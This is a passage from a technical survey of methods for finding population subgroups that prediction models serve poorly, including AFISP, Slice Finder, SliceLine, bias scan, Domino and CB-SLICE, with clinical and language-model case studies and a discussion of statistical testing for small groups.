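AUROC also depends on who is in the group. Suppose a model can tell visibly ill patients from well ones but nothing more, that everyone who deteriorates is visibly ill, and that 95% of those who do not deteriorate are well. Its AUROC is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975 over everybody and 0.5 among the visibly ill, even though it scores all ill patients the same way. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* reports a real case in the other direction. A model that predicts prolonged opioid use after surgery had a higher AUC for Black patients than for white ones, and the difference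 shrank once the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics. A low AUROC among very sick patients is still a practical problem, since staff on a ward full of them cannot rely on the alerts, but it is weaker evidence that the model serves these patients worse than others who are equally ill.

### From a worst-case set to named groups

A worst 10% that a loss predictor has picked out is only a list of patients. To describe it, Subbaswamy and colleagues proceeded as follows:

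1. They set a minimum acceptable AUROC of 0.944, the score of a simpler model that they had trained for comparison. The worst-served set fell below this at sizes of about 10% or less, so they took the worst 10%.
2. They labelled every patient as inside or outside that set and trained a second model to predict the label from the 91 attributes. The method, called SIRUS, grows many decision trees on random samples of the data and keeps the short conditions that recur across trees, such as "sepsis and anaemia". Each condition could use up to three attributes.
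3. They treated each condition as the definition of a group, and computed the AUROC for everyone in the test data who met it, including people outside the worst 10%.
4. They kept the groups whose AUROC was significantly below 0.944 after a correction for the number of tests, and whose expected loss was at least 0.4 standard deviations higher than that of other patients.

Conditions that recur in many trees are less likely to depend on chance features of the sample, and keeping them short makes them readable. But these restrictions also make the conditions fit the worst-served set only loosely. With a cut-off that caught 80% of that set, SIRUS also flagged 13.7% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 patients, it would flag 80 of the 100 in the set and 123 of the 900 outside it, so about 60% of the flagged patients would be outside the set.

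The procedure produced 13 groups, nine of which combined more than one trait. None contained more than about 5% of patients. The table shows some of the groups.

| Group | Patients | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |
| Sepsis and anaemia | 606 | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) |
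| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
| Nonspecific lung disease without infection | 422 | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |
| Everyone | 60,998 | 0.986 (0.985–0.987) |

Checking one illness at a time would have caught sepsis and acute respiratory failure but understated how badly the model does when a patient has both. It might well have missed the worst group, because neither anaemia nor nonspecific lung disease is among the 13 by itself.

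The 13 groups overlap, so they amount to fewer than 13 separate findings. Eight involve nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure, and many patients must belong to several of these. Two groups have the same description, nonspecific lung disease with hypoxemia (low blood oxygen), but different numbers of patients, so one description is presumably a misprint.

The reported p-values also look too small. For nonspecific lung disease without infection, the 95% interval includes the threshold of 0.944, yet the p-value is below 0.0001. The test seems to have treated 100 resamples of the same patients as 100 independent results, which makes any difference look more certain than it is. This hardly matters for the groups near 0.81, but it makes the findings for those above 0.90 less certain. Subbaswamy and colleagues also used the same patients to propose the groups and to test them. *Measurement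 Under Selection* (2026), which deals with failures of language models, accepts searches of this kind as a source of candidates only if the evaluator keeps proposing candidates separate from validating them.

### Comparison with an exhaustive search

Subbaswamy and colleagues compared AFISP with Slice Finder, an earlier program that tries every description up to a chosen length. There were 34,716 descriptions with at most two attributes, and Slice Finder returned 748 of them as describing badly served groups. Subbaswamy and colleagues report that these include all 13 of AFISP's groups. This is puzzling because they had set Slice Finder to ignore groups of fewer than 400 patients, and two of the 13 are smaller than that.

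Most of the 748 closely resembled one of the 13, and those that did not had AUROCs of about 0.9 or more. A doctor could read 13 descriptions in a few minutes, whereas 748 heavily overlapping ones would need sorting first. But someone responsible for safety may prefer the longer list, because a short one can leave out a group that matters.

Nobody can tell from real data which method is more accurate, because the full set of badly served groups is unknown. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore simulated 10,000 people with ten yes/no features. They created one badly served group, defined by two of the features, by flipping each member's outcome with a probability of one half. They report that over 50 trials, Slice Finder found the group 94.6% of the time and AFISP 83.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.073).

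Fifty trials cannot produce those percentages. They are the midpoints of the confidence intervals, which correspond to 49 successes for Slice Finder (98%) and 43 for AFISP (86%). On these counts the p-value is between about 0.03 and 0.06, depending on the statistical test, so Slice Finder's advantage is probably real. AFISP missed the planted group in seven trials even though it was easy to find, making up 25% of the data, at least five times the share of any group in the hospital study.

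AFISP's advantage is speed. In a second simulation on a 64-core server, Slice Finder's running time grew much faster than AFISP's as the number of features rose from 25 to 5,000. This is because 25 yes/no features give 1,250 descriptions of one or two features, while 5,000 give 50 million, and AFISP never lists them. AFISP can also warn of a problem when SIRUS finds no short rule that describes the worst-served set, because the AUROC will still fall as that set shrinks.

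### Adding training data for one group

Once developers find a poorly served group, they can test whether the problem can be fixed. Subbaswamy and colleagues did this for patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, retraining the model with increasing numbers of these patients while keeping the rest of the training data the same. With 2,000 such patients in the training data, the group's AUROC rose to about the level of many of the other 12 groups. The AUROC over all patients also improved.

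They call the gap largely fixable, which seems optimistic, since most of the other groups were between 0.89 and 0.93. The extra patients also came from hospitals that had contributed to the test data but not to the original training data. The model may therefore have improved partly because it learned how those hospitals record and treat patients, and not just because it was trained on more people with these two conditions. Adding the same number of other patients from the same hospitals would have separated the two effects.

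### Clinical audits from 2026

Newer clinical work also searches without a fixed list of groups, but it forms the groups differently. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a random forest to predict the outcome itself, such as death, and count two patients as similar if many of the forest's trees sort them together. Clusters of similar patients become "pockets". They then measure the audited model's average error in each pocket, predicted minus actual, on a separate sample, so the patients used to find the pockets are not also used to test them. The same pockets can be used to audit several models.

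Modenesi and colleagues first examined a commercial score that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. An earlier study by Obermeyer and colleagues had shown that the score predicted costs, and so understated the needs of Black patients, who incurred lower costs when equally ill. Modenesi and colleagues used 48,784 synthetic yearly patient records that imitate the original ones, and converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions per patient, close to the true average of 1.36, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In a pocket of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, which made up a third of all records, the score predicted 0.78 conditions too few. In the four healthier pockets, it predicted between 0.19 and 0.72 too many.

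Race was not used to form the pockets, but the underestimated pocket contained 49% of Black patients' records and only 33% of white patients'. Within that pocket, the score also underestimated Black patients more, with a shortfall 0.61 conditions larger than for white patients. An overall comparison by race would have combined these two effects.

The second case is APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care. Across 20,923 stays at 40 hospitals, it predicted that 11.0% of patients would die, and 8.1% did.

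| Pocket | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, mostly without a blood gas test | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Mostly on ventilators | 21.2% | 16.9% |

The first two pockets have almost the same predicted risk, but patients in the second died more than twice as often. Grouping patients by predicted risk would have put the two pockets together. The ventilator result is much less certain than the low-risk one. The researchers could not test a fourth pocket, of neurological patients, because too many of them came from a single hospital. They describe this analysis as exploratory because they added it after reading the test data for another purpose.

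Because the pockets reflect what predicts the outcome, they can miss errors linked to a feature unrelated to the outcome. In simulations of such errors, groups learned from the model's own errors located the problem better. That method is closer to what AFISP does.

Small groups are hard to assess whichever method an evaluator uses. Enock (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, looked for patients about whom different clinical models disagree. The signal was clear for patients with any cardiac diagnosis, but estimates for smaller combinations within that group were less certain. Enock treats such findings as reasons to check further, not as proof that a model is biased or unsafe.

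### Language models

Researchers have also searched for groups that language models serve badly, though mostly in altered form. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) come closest to the intersectional question in *LLM GerryMandering*. They wrote descriptions of 10,000 fictional Indians, varying gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic status, caste and religion, and had 13 open models answer 82 questionnaire items about each person. They tested all 738 pairs of traits that at least 50 of the characters shared.

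Rahul and colleagues looked for effects of combined traits that exceed the sum of the separate effects. Many audits flag a combination when a model's answers about it are further from the average than its answers about either trait alone. Rahul and colleagues show that this test can flag a combination even when the separate effects simply add up. Suppose a model rates women 3 points above average on anxiety and Muslims 4 points above average on depression. If the two effects simply add, its answers about a Muslim woman are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the average, which is further than for either trait alone.

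In the average model, 3.0% of the pairs, or about 22 of the 738, stood out when measured against the sum. The usual criterion, with the same statistical safeguards, flagged 7.1%, or 52, and only about nine pairs met both criteria. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation was the strongest pairing in all 13 models. Changing only the traits of otherwise identical characters confirmed this result and also revealed an interaction between caste and class in 12 models. However, the questionnaire measures assumptions about people in the models' answers, not harm to anyone.

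Evidence from real users is rarer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that language-model agents' success rate on tasks was 11.2 percentage points lower for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The gap was nearly 12 points among people aged 35 to 54 and 19 points among those aged 55 and over, so dialect and age together identified people whom the agents served much worse. The researchers had fixed these groups in advance, and an open search might have found a group that was served even worse. Simulated users, which developers often use in place of people, also predicted results less reliably for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

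Other studies search over texts instead of people. *SHARP* (2026) ranks language models mainly by their average harm score on the worst 5% of prompts. Li and colleagues use the same tail average, but *SHARP* applies it to the scores of individual prompts, so it measures how bad the worst answers are without showing whom they affect. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) looks for kinds of comment that a model wrongly classifies as toxic or harmless, such as comments about a particular demographic group. It recovered several known groups with 2–10% of the available labels by choosing which errors to show to a human annotator. *BehaviorBox* (2025) adapts this kind of search to find types of text on which one language model does better than another.

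### How far the three main cases go

The warfarin, satellite and hospital studies show that the search is practical on real data, and that models with similar averages can differ greatly in the tail. None of them found an unsuspected group of people disadvantaged by a combination of race, sex and class, which was the original motivation for the search. The warfarin search could use race, but it produced only a number, with no description of the patients. The hospital search produced descriptions but left race out. The satellite study concerned places and years. It made a successful prediction about later images, but average loss would have picked the same model if Li and colleagues had not altered the models.

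The groups named in the hospital study also need to be tested on new patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues could not test them outside the Johns Hopkins network because all their data came from it. Until someone does, the 13 descriptions are best treated as a list of groups to investigate.

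## Searching only among groups that can be described

The size-based search finds a set of people who may share no description, so an evaluator who wants one has to look for it afterwards, as in the hospital study that used AFISP. The main alternative is to start with a large family of groups that can each be described in words or by a simple rule, and search it for the group on which the model does worst. The family can contain millions of groups, but the search will miss any group outside it, however badly the model serves that group.

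### Auditing as a learning problem

Kearns and colleagues let the evaluator choose any family of groups over the protected attributes. They score the unfairness of each group as

group's share of the population × |acceptance rate in the group − overall acceptance rate|,

and a model passes if no group in the family scores above a limit γ (gamma). A parallel definition uses false positive rates.

Weighting by size effectively sets a minimum group size. Suppose a model accepts 50% of people overall. A group with 20% of the population and an acceptance rate of 30% scores 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. A group with 2% of the population, all of whom the model rejects, scores 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01. If γ is 0.02, the model fails because of the larger group, and no group below 4% of the population could make it fail.

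Finding such a group is the same problem as learning to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes. In the example, the model accepts 55% of the people outside the larger group. The rule "rejected if in the group, accepted otherwise" is therefore correct for 70% of the group and 55% of everyone else, or 58% of people overall. Guessing would be correct for 50%, so the rule gains 8 percentage points, which is twice the group's unfairness score. This relationship holds for every group when the overall acceptance rate is 50%. Any unfairly treated group therefore gives a rule that predicts the model's decisions better than guessing, and any such rule identifies an unfairly treated group.

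Learning theorists call this task weak agnostic learning. It is "agnostic" because no rule in the family has to be perfect, and "weak" because the learner only has to beat guessing by some margin whenever the best rule beats guessing by a larger one. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing and weak agnostic learning are equivalent, apart from small differences in the margins.

This equivalence makes the search for violations hard in the worst case, both for groups defined by combinations of yes/no attributes and for linear threshold groups, whose members have a weighted sum of attributes above some cut-off. But the equivalence also holds for each population separately, so a learning method that works on a particular dataset can be used to audit a model on that dataset. The evaluator labels each person with the model's decision, fits a classifier from the chosen family to those labels, and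 computes the unfairness score of the group the classifier picks out. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression this way to search linear threshold groups over 18 protected attributes in data on crime in American communities.

This takes little more computation than fitting a model, but it can miss a violation without warning. Ordinary linear regression fails on the example of the model that accepts only Black men and white women. Neither race nor gender alone predicts the decisions, so both coefficients are zero and the regression flags nobody. Yet Black women are a linear threshold group, with an unfairness score of 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. Adding a term for the combination of race and gender would fix this case, but the evaluator would have to think of including it.

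The size-based search does not avoid the difficulty either, because estimating conditional risk is also a learning problem.

### Adding one condition at a time

For data in tables, a program can test the combinations directly. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe Slice Finder, the program that the hospital study used for comparison. Its slices are combinations of attribute values, such as "lives in Germany and has a bachelor's degree". It compares each slice with everyone outside it, using the effect size

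√2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside),

which measures the gap against the usual spread of individual losses. A slice is problematic if its effect size reaches a threshold T and a statistical test suggests that the gap is not due to chance. The search goes as follows:

1. Divide numerical attributes into ranges, and put rare values of other attributes together as "other".
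2. Test every slice that has a single condition, and report the problematic ones.
3. Add one more condition to each slice that was not problematic. Skip any new slice that lies wholly inside one already reported.
4. Test the new slices and repeat, until there are enough problematic slices or none left to test.

This search can find disadvantages that cancel out when each attribute is considered alone. If a model errs only on Black women and white men, slices with one condition may not show unusually high error, but the search goes on to pairs of conditions and finds both groups. Slice Finder also has a faster version based on a decision tree, which can miss such pairs because it picks each split for its immediate benefit. The tree also cannot report overlapping slices.

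The skipping rule in step 3 keeps the report short, but it can leave out an intersectional group. In Microsoft's results from Gender Shades, the effect size is 0.33 for women, 0.50 for darker-skinned people and 0.60 for darker-skinned women. With T at 0.4, a value that Chung and colleagues use in their experiments, Slice Finder would report darker-skinned people and never test darker-skinned women. With T at 0.55, it would report darker-skinned women. An evaluator who wants to find intersectional groups should therefore try several thresholds, which the program's slider makes easy.

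Chung and colleagues tested the search by planting problematic slices, in which they flipped each label with a probability of one half. The full search found these slices more accurately than the decision tree did, and both were more accurate than clustering. On real data, large clusters of similar people had effect sizes around zero, because a group of similar people is not necessarily one the model serves badly.

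Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that the skipping rule may hide the slices with the largest errors. Their program, SliceLine, drops the rule and ranks all slices by a single score:

score = w × (slice's average error / overall average error − 1) − (1 − w) × (n / slice size − 1),

where n is the number of people in the data and w is the weight on errors as opposed to size. To be reported, a slice needs a positive score and a minimum size, by default 1% of the data or 32 people, whichever is larger.

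SliceLine saves time by working out which slices cannot qualify. Everyone in a combination also belongs to each of the simpler slices that make it up, so the combination cannot have more people or more errors than any of them. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 people, w is 0.95 and the minimum size is 100. One slice has 300 people and 60 errors. Any narrower slice inside it would score highest if all 60 errors fell among just 100 people, and even then the score would be

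0.95 × (6 − 1) − 0.05 × (100 − 1) = −0.2.

SliceLine can therefore discard everything inside that slice without reading the data again. It also discards combinations that cannot beat the best slices found so far. Because it discards nothing that could qualify, it always finds the slices with the highest scores.

The search is fast enough for large datasets. On census records of 32,561 people with 14 attributes, no run took more than 68 seconds on a large server. On 192 million rows from the advertising company Criteo, a cluster of computers searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes. Correlated attributes make the search harder, because even long combinations still describe many people. Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions on three of their datasets, so the guarantee covers only short descriptions for those datasets. They also cut numerical attributes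 into ten bands of equal width, which brings back the problem of cut-points.

The published algorithm lists 0.5 as the default for the weight w, but no slice can have a positive score at that setting, because it would have to contain more errors than the model made in total. Most of the experiments use 0.95. At that weight, a slice with 20% of the population needs an error rate about 1.2 times the average to be reported, a slice with 5% needs twice the average, and a slice with 1% needs 6.2 times. SliceLine can therefore overlook small groups even when they are above the minimum size. On the Gender Shades figures, it correctly ranks darker-skinned women, who score 2.0, above darker-skinned people as a whole, who score 0.9.

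### Searching over sets of values

A model may be slightly wrong about several related groups, none of which stands out alone. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) presents a method called bias scan for such cases. Each group is defined by one or more values of each attribute, so a group could be everyone in their twenties or sixties who lives in one of three districts. Four attributes with five values each produce 31⁴, or 923,521, groups.

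Bias scan looks for groups whose risk the model consistently overestimates or underestimates. It asks how much better the predictions would fit the outcomes if the odds for everyone in the group were multiplied by the same number q:

score = max over q of { log q × (number of positive outcomes) − Σ log(1 − p + qp) },

where p is each person's predicted risk. The search improves one attribute at a time:

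1. Take the current group, choose an attribute and admit all of its values.
2. Keep the set of values that gives the highest score, leaving the other attributes unchanged.
3. Go through the remaining attributes in the same way, and start again in a new random order until the score stops rising.

Step 2 is fast, even though five values have 31 possible sets. For any fixed q, the score is a sum of separate contributions from the values, so the best set contains just the values with positive contributions. As q moves away from 1, a value's contribution can turn from positive to negative only once. The search therefore compares at most five sets when the model underestimates risk, and at most five when it overestimates it. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) presents a later method, *Conditional Bias Scan*, that also relies on this kind of fast subset scanning. The weakness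 is in step 3, where the search can stop at a group that no change to a single attribute would improve, even if a worse-served group exists elsewhere.

In simulations, Zhang and Neill planted errors affecting 100 people and compared bias scan with a regression that included combinations of attributes. The regression found the errors more often when they were all in one combination of two or three attributes. When the errors were spread over several related combinations, bias scan found them about 60% of the time and the regression about 25%.

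They also examined COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,172 people. They converted the scores into predicted rates and found no significant gap between predicted and actual rates by race. The gaps were larger when defendants were grouped by number of earlier offences. Among defendants with more than five, 72% reoffended, against a predicted 60%, while among those with none, 29% reoffended, against a predicted 38%. After they adjusted the predictions for earlier offences, the scan found two more groups with gaps. Men under 25 reoffended at a rate of 60%, against a predicted 50%, and 202 women who were charged with misdemeanours and had COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 reoffended at a rate of 21%, against a predicted 38%.

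There is no obvious reason for that group to include women with scores of 3 and 6 but not 4 and 5. The list of scores looks like overfitting, and a penalty meant to discourage complicated descriptions did not remove it. Kearns and colleagues make this objection to the method in general, arguing that it tries to audit all possible subgroups, which creates a severe multiple-testing problem, whereas their own families of groups have a limited VC dimension. The VC dimension measures a family's flexibility as the largest number of people that its groups can divide up in every possible way. When it is limited, a large enough sample gives accurate unfairness scores for all the groups at once.

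The contrast seems overstated. Bias scan does not search all possible subgroups, and a family of 923,521 groups has a VC dimension of at most 19, because dividing 20 people in every possible way would take over a million groups. Linear threshold groups over 18 attributes also have a VC dimension of 19. Zhang and Neill also account for the size of the search by repeating it on simulated outcomes. Overfitting is still a risk. When they held out half of the data, the groups they found in the first half showed bias in the same direction in the held-out half, but less of it.

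Even a small group can greatly affect a decision. In credit data, the scan found 825 heavy borrowers with several kinds of late payment. A model predicted a delinquency rate of 90% for them, but the actual rate was 79%. They made up 1.7% of customers but 470 of the 496 whom the model ranked as riskiest. Correcting their odds reduced that number to 286.

### Images and text without recorded attributes

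A photograph has no columns of data that a program can combine to define groups. But a neural network turns each image or text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and similar inputs usually get similar numbers. An evaluator can search for groups of inputs that have similar representations and that the model handles badly, then try to describe what the inputs in each group have in common.

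In *The Spotlight* (2021), d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues look for the single round region with the highest average loss. Cases at the centre count fully, and the weight given to a case falls to zero at the edge. The total weight must reach a minimum, so this resembles the size-based search, except that the members must also be similar. The program starts with a region that covers all the data and gradually shrinks it towards the worst part. It then reduces the losses of the cases it has found and searches again. Each search took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

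They tried this on a model that guesses gender from photographs, without giving the search any labels for age or race. Five searches found faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor lighting, and Asian faces. The images with the highest individual losses had no clear theme in common. For a model that rates product reviews, the first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently called negative because it had learned only from English. The individual reviews with the highest losses were mostly ones whose star rating contradicted their text.

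A person still has to recognise the pattern in a region. On chest X-rays, d'Eon and colleagues recognised only a couple of patterns, and they note that they lacked expertise in radiology. They also found that very small regions were too selective to show a pattern and very large ones too mixed, and settled on 2% of the data for images and 5% for other inputs.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added automatic naming. It uses a system such as CLIP, which gives images and captions representations in the same space. Domino groups cases that are close together in that space and share a true label and a prediction, so each group tends to contain one kind of mistake. To name a group, it takes the group's average representation, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and returns the phrase that best fits the difference.

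Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known slice that the model served badly, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino correctly identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its first choice of name was right for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on what had caused the errors. Domino still missed nearly two thirds of the slices, and the researchers warn that such tools can give a false sense of security. They add that CLIP learned from the web and may reproduce its biases, which could make some underrepresented groups harder to find.

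A plausible description doesn't prove that the model does badly on the group described. Domino always returns the best phrase on its list, even if none fits well. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people use such tools, found that a description can fit most images in a slice even when the model doesn't do badly across all the images that fit the description. Different people also drew different conclusions from the same slice. The evaluator should collect all the cases that match the description, including those outside the slice, and measure the error rate again, as AFISP does.

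CB-SLICE, which Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues presented in *CB-SLICE* (2026), tries to tie the name more closely to the cause of the error. It works only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "blond hair" or "medium size", and then use only those predictions to choose an answer. The method has three steps:

1. Change each predicted concept in the misclassified cases, and keep the concepts that affect the answer most.
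2. Cluster the misclassified cases by those concepts, favouring clusters whose members share both the true concepts and the predicted ones.
3. Describe each cluster by the concepts that, when changed, would do most to move cases out of it.

The table shows how well three methods recovered known slices in four collections of images. For each known slice, the score is the share of the ten most typical images in the method's best-matching slice that belonged to the known slice. All three methods were applied to the same type of concept model.

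| Test | CB-SLICE | Domino | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water birds on mismatched backgrounds | 83% | 62% | 0% |
| Blond men and women with heavy makeup | 84% | 64% | 10% |
| Cats outdoors and dogs indoors | 91% | 86% | 13% |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 100% | 41% | 5% |

CB-SLICE had a considerable advantage here because the concepts included the features that defined the known slices, such as the bird's background. In practice, someone has to supply a complete list of concepts. If a concept is missing, it may be the one that matters, as with a missing core attribute.

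The explanations can still be useful. One cluster consisted of land birds that the model mistook for water birds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized, a trait that belonged almost entirely to water birds in this dataset. Another consisted of blond men without a big nose. The model recognised each concept correctly but still gave the wrong answer. Only about 1.5% of the men had both traits, compared with about 22% of the women, so the model had seen few such men, which is a simple way for intersectional error to arise.

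CB-SLICE clusters only mistakes, so its clusters don't measure error rates. Konforti and colleagues report that the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, although that is one of the known problem slices. An evaluator has to go back to the full data to find out how serious each problem is.

### Searches for language models

If an evaluator already has a few examples of a failure, a person can help a program find the rest. In Zhang and colleagues' active slice discovery method, a classifier learns from a small set of comments that an annotator has marked as inside or outside a slice. The program then selects another comment, usually one with the least certain classification, and the annotator marks whether it belongs to the slice. The program adds this label to the training data and repeats the process.

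They tested this on a collection of online comments, using internal representations from the language model Llama 3.1. The number of labels needed varied a good deal between slices. For the slice of comments that readers had marked "disagree", the best classifier was correct on 85.8% of comments with 250 of the 12,504 labels. That setup needed careful tuning, and a simpler one reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels. Slices about identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, probably because they share obvious words. For some slices based on readers' reactions, accuracy barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

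People had already defined the slices in these tests, so the experiments show that the method can find more members of a known slice with little effort, but not that it can discover a slice nobody suspected.

*BehaviorBox* needs no starting examples, but it compares two language models instead of looking for the failures of one. For each word in a large body of text, it combines a representation of the word in context with the probability each model gave that word. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each representation into a few recurring features, then finds types of text on which the models differ. The program keeps the features for which the two models' probabilities differ enough. Another language model names these features, and people correct or reject the names.

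Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had almost identical average performance, yet comparing them produced more distinguishing features than any other comparison. The chat version of the smaller Llama 2 model predicted text much worse on average than the original, but did better on 17 of the 26 features. Many features involve details such as tabs, quotation marks and old spellings, so they help in choosing a model for a particular kind of text but do not show which people a model serves badly.

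Some recent work again drops the requirement that groups have a description. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for kinds of question on which a language model is overconfident or underconfident. They train a network to place questions with similar errors in confidence near each other, then average the errors in each neighbourhood. To keep the network from isolating every question and reproducing individual mistakes, they penalise neighbourhoods that contain too few questions, which works much like a minimum group size. Across twelve models and four benchmarks, they often found overconfidence in some regions and underconfidence in others, which would cancel out in an overall check of confidence, though some models had much the same bias throughout.

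### Comparison with the size-based search

| Method | Does the result have a name? | Badly served groups it can miss | Computing cost | What a clean result proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size-based search | Only after a further step | Those the loss predictor fails to flag | Fitting a loss predictor for each fold | Little, unless the loss predictor is accurate |
| Learning method as auditor | Depends on the family of groups | Those outside the family or too hard for the method to learn | Fitting one or a few models | That this method found no violation |
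| Slice Finder and SliceLine | Yes | Those without a short description, or too small for the score | Seconds to hours; grows quickly with the number of attributes | That no slice of the lengths searched met the criteria in this test set |
| Bias scan | Yes, but it may be an odd list of values | Those a search of one attribute at a time does not reach | Low for each pass over the attributes | That the scan found no significant group |
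| Spotlight, Domino and CB-SLICE | Domino and CB-SLICE suggest one | Those scattered across the representation, or without a matching concept | Low once the representations exist; CB-SLICE needs its own type of model | Very little |

A search that finds no problem is clearest when it comes from SliceLine, because SliceLine's search is exact. Slice Finder's result is nearly as clear if it has tested every slice, because it skips slices only after finding a problem. But neither result covers people whose disadvantages add up in many different ways. Suppose there are ten unrelated traits, each shared by 20% of the population, and a model's error rate is 5% for people with none of them and rises by 3 percentage points with each trait a person has. The worst-served 12% are the people with four or more traits, and their average error rate is 18%. No single short combination of traits describes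 them. The worst slice with at least 12% of the population is everyone with a particular trait, whose error rate is only 13.4%. A linear threshold group could describe the 12% exactly, as "at least four of these ten".

The size-based search includes all these groups in principle, but its loss predictor may miss people, so a slice search is a useful check. Suppose the corrected estimate for the worst 5% is an error rate of 15%, but SliceLine finds a slice of 6% of the population with an error rate of 22%. Unless the slice's error rate is high by chance, the loss predictor has missed some of the people the model serves worst.

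For tables with well-recorded attributes, SliceLine is probably the best place to start when someone has to act on the result, for instance by collecting more data on a named group. Bias scan is better for predicted risks when small errors may be spread over related categories, and a learning method is better when disadvantages build up over many attributes. For images and text without useful records, Spotlight and Domino can help the developer decide what to investigate, and CB-SLICE can help explain the errors if the developer is willing to build a concept model. Active slice discovery is useful for studying a failure someone has already noticed, and *BehaviorBox* is useful for choosing between two language models. The size-based search is most useful when the evaluator needs a figure for how badly the model might serve any sizeable group, including one that nobody can name.

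## Telling a real disparity from chance

A search always returns a worst group, even when the model treats everyone alike. An evaluator who finds a group with a 30% error rate therefore has to work out whether the model serves these people badly or the result is due to chance in the test set. Chance can mislead because error rates in small groups are imprecise, and because the worst of many groups tends to be one whose result was bad by luck.

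### Small groups

In a test set of 2,000, a group with 5% of the population has about 100 people. If the model errs on 30 of them, the standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably between 21% and 39%. A group with 1% of the population has about 20 people. If the model errs on six of them, the standard error is 10.2 points and the range runs from about 10% to 50%.

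An evaluator who flags every gap above a fixed size, such as 10 points, ignores this difference. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) choose the test according to the group's size. To check statistical parity, they count the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error and compares the result with a bell curve. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which starts by treating all possible proportions of people in these four categories as equally likely. It then updates this assumption with the counts, draws many plausible sets of proportions from the result, and calculates the gap for each. The test flags the group if the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero.

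In data on defendants and on incomes, a fixed limit of 10 points flagged small groups whose gaps could easily have been due to chance. In large groups, it missed smaller gaps that chance could not easily explain. For one small group of defendants, the fixed limit flagged a disparity in about half of 20 random splits of the data, whereas the size-adaptive test gave the same result in all 20.

The same calculation shows when a group is too small to test at all. If a model refuses 30% of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least six refusals to count as disadvantaged. If it refuses 50%, the group needs nine. If it refuses 90%, even ten refusals out of ten are not enough, and the group needs at least 35 members, all refused.

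The Bayesian test raises slightly too many false alarms in groups this small. Suppose the model refuses 30% of applicants and treats a group of ten like everyone else. The test flags the group as disadvantaged if the model refuses six or more of them, which happens 4.7% of the time. It also flags the group as favoured if the model refuses nobody, which happens 2.8% of the time. The false alarm rate is therefore about 7.5%, not the intended 5%. A bigger limitation is that Ferrara and colleagues test each group separately without adjusting for the number of groups.

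It is also hard to show that a model serves a small group well. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, imagines a rule that a system may fail on at most 5% of tasks. An auditor checks 400 random cases and passes the system if no more than 11 fail. Suppose the system fails on 15% of cases from a group with 1% of the traffic, and on 2% of all others. It passes the audit 84.9% of the time, since the auditor sees only about four cases from the group. If the group's true failure rate were 2% instead, the auditor would need 312 of its cases for an 80% chance of showing that it meets the limit. Collecting them by random sampling from all traffic would take 31,200 cases. An auditor who knows which group to check can sample it directly and avoid most of this work, but in an open search the auditor does not know the group in advance.

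### Picking the worst of many groups

Suppose a model errs on 10% of people whatever group they belong to, and an evaluator divides 2,000 people into 100 groups of 20. The chance that at least one group shows an error rate of 30% or more is 68%. With 20 groups of 100, this practically never happens. A finer search is therefore more likely to turn up large disparities by chance, both because it produces more groups and because each group is smaller.

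Selection also exaggerates disparities that are real. *Measurement Under Selection* describes an audit of a language model's answers to questions about long documents. Among the 57 cases used for the search, questions with one property had an error rate 36 points lower than the others. Among the 58 cases held back, the difference was only 5 points. The 36-point figure was probably far too high, though the true difference may not be zero.

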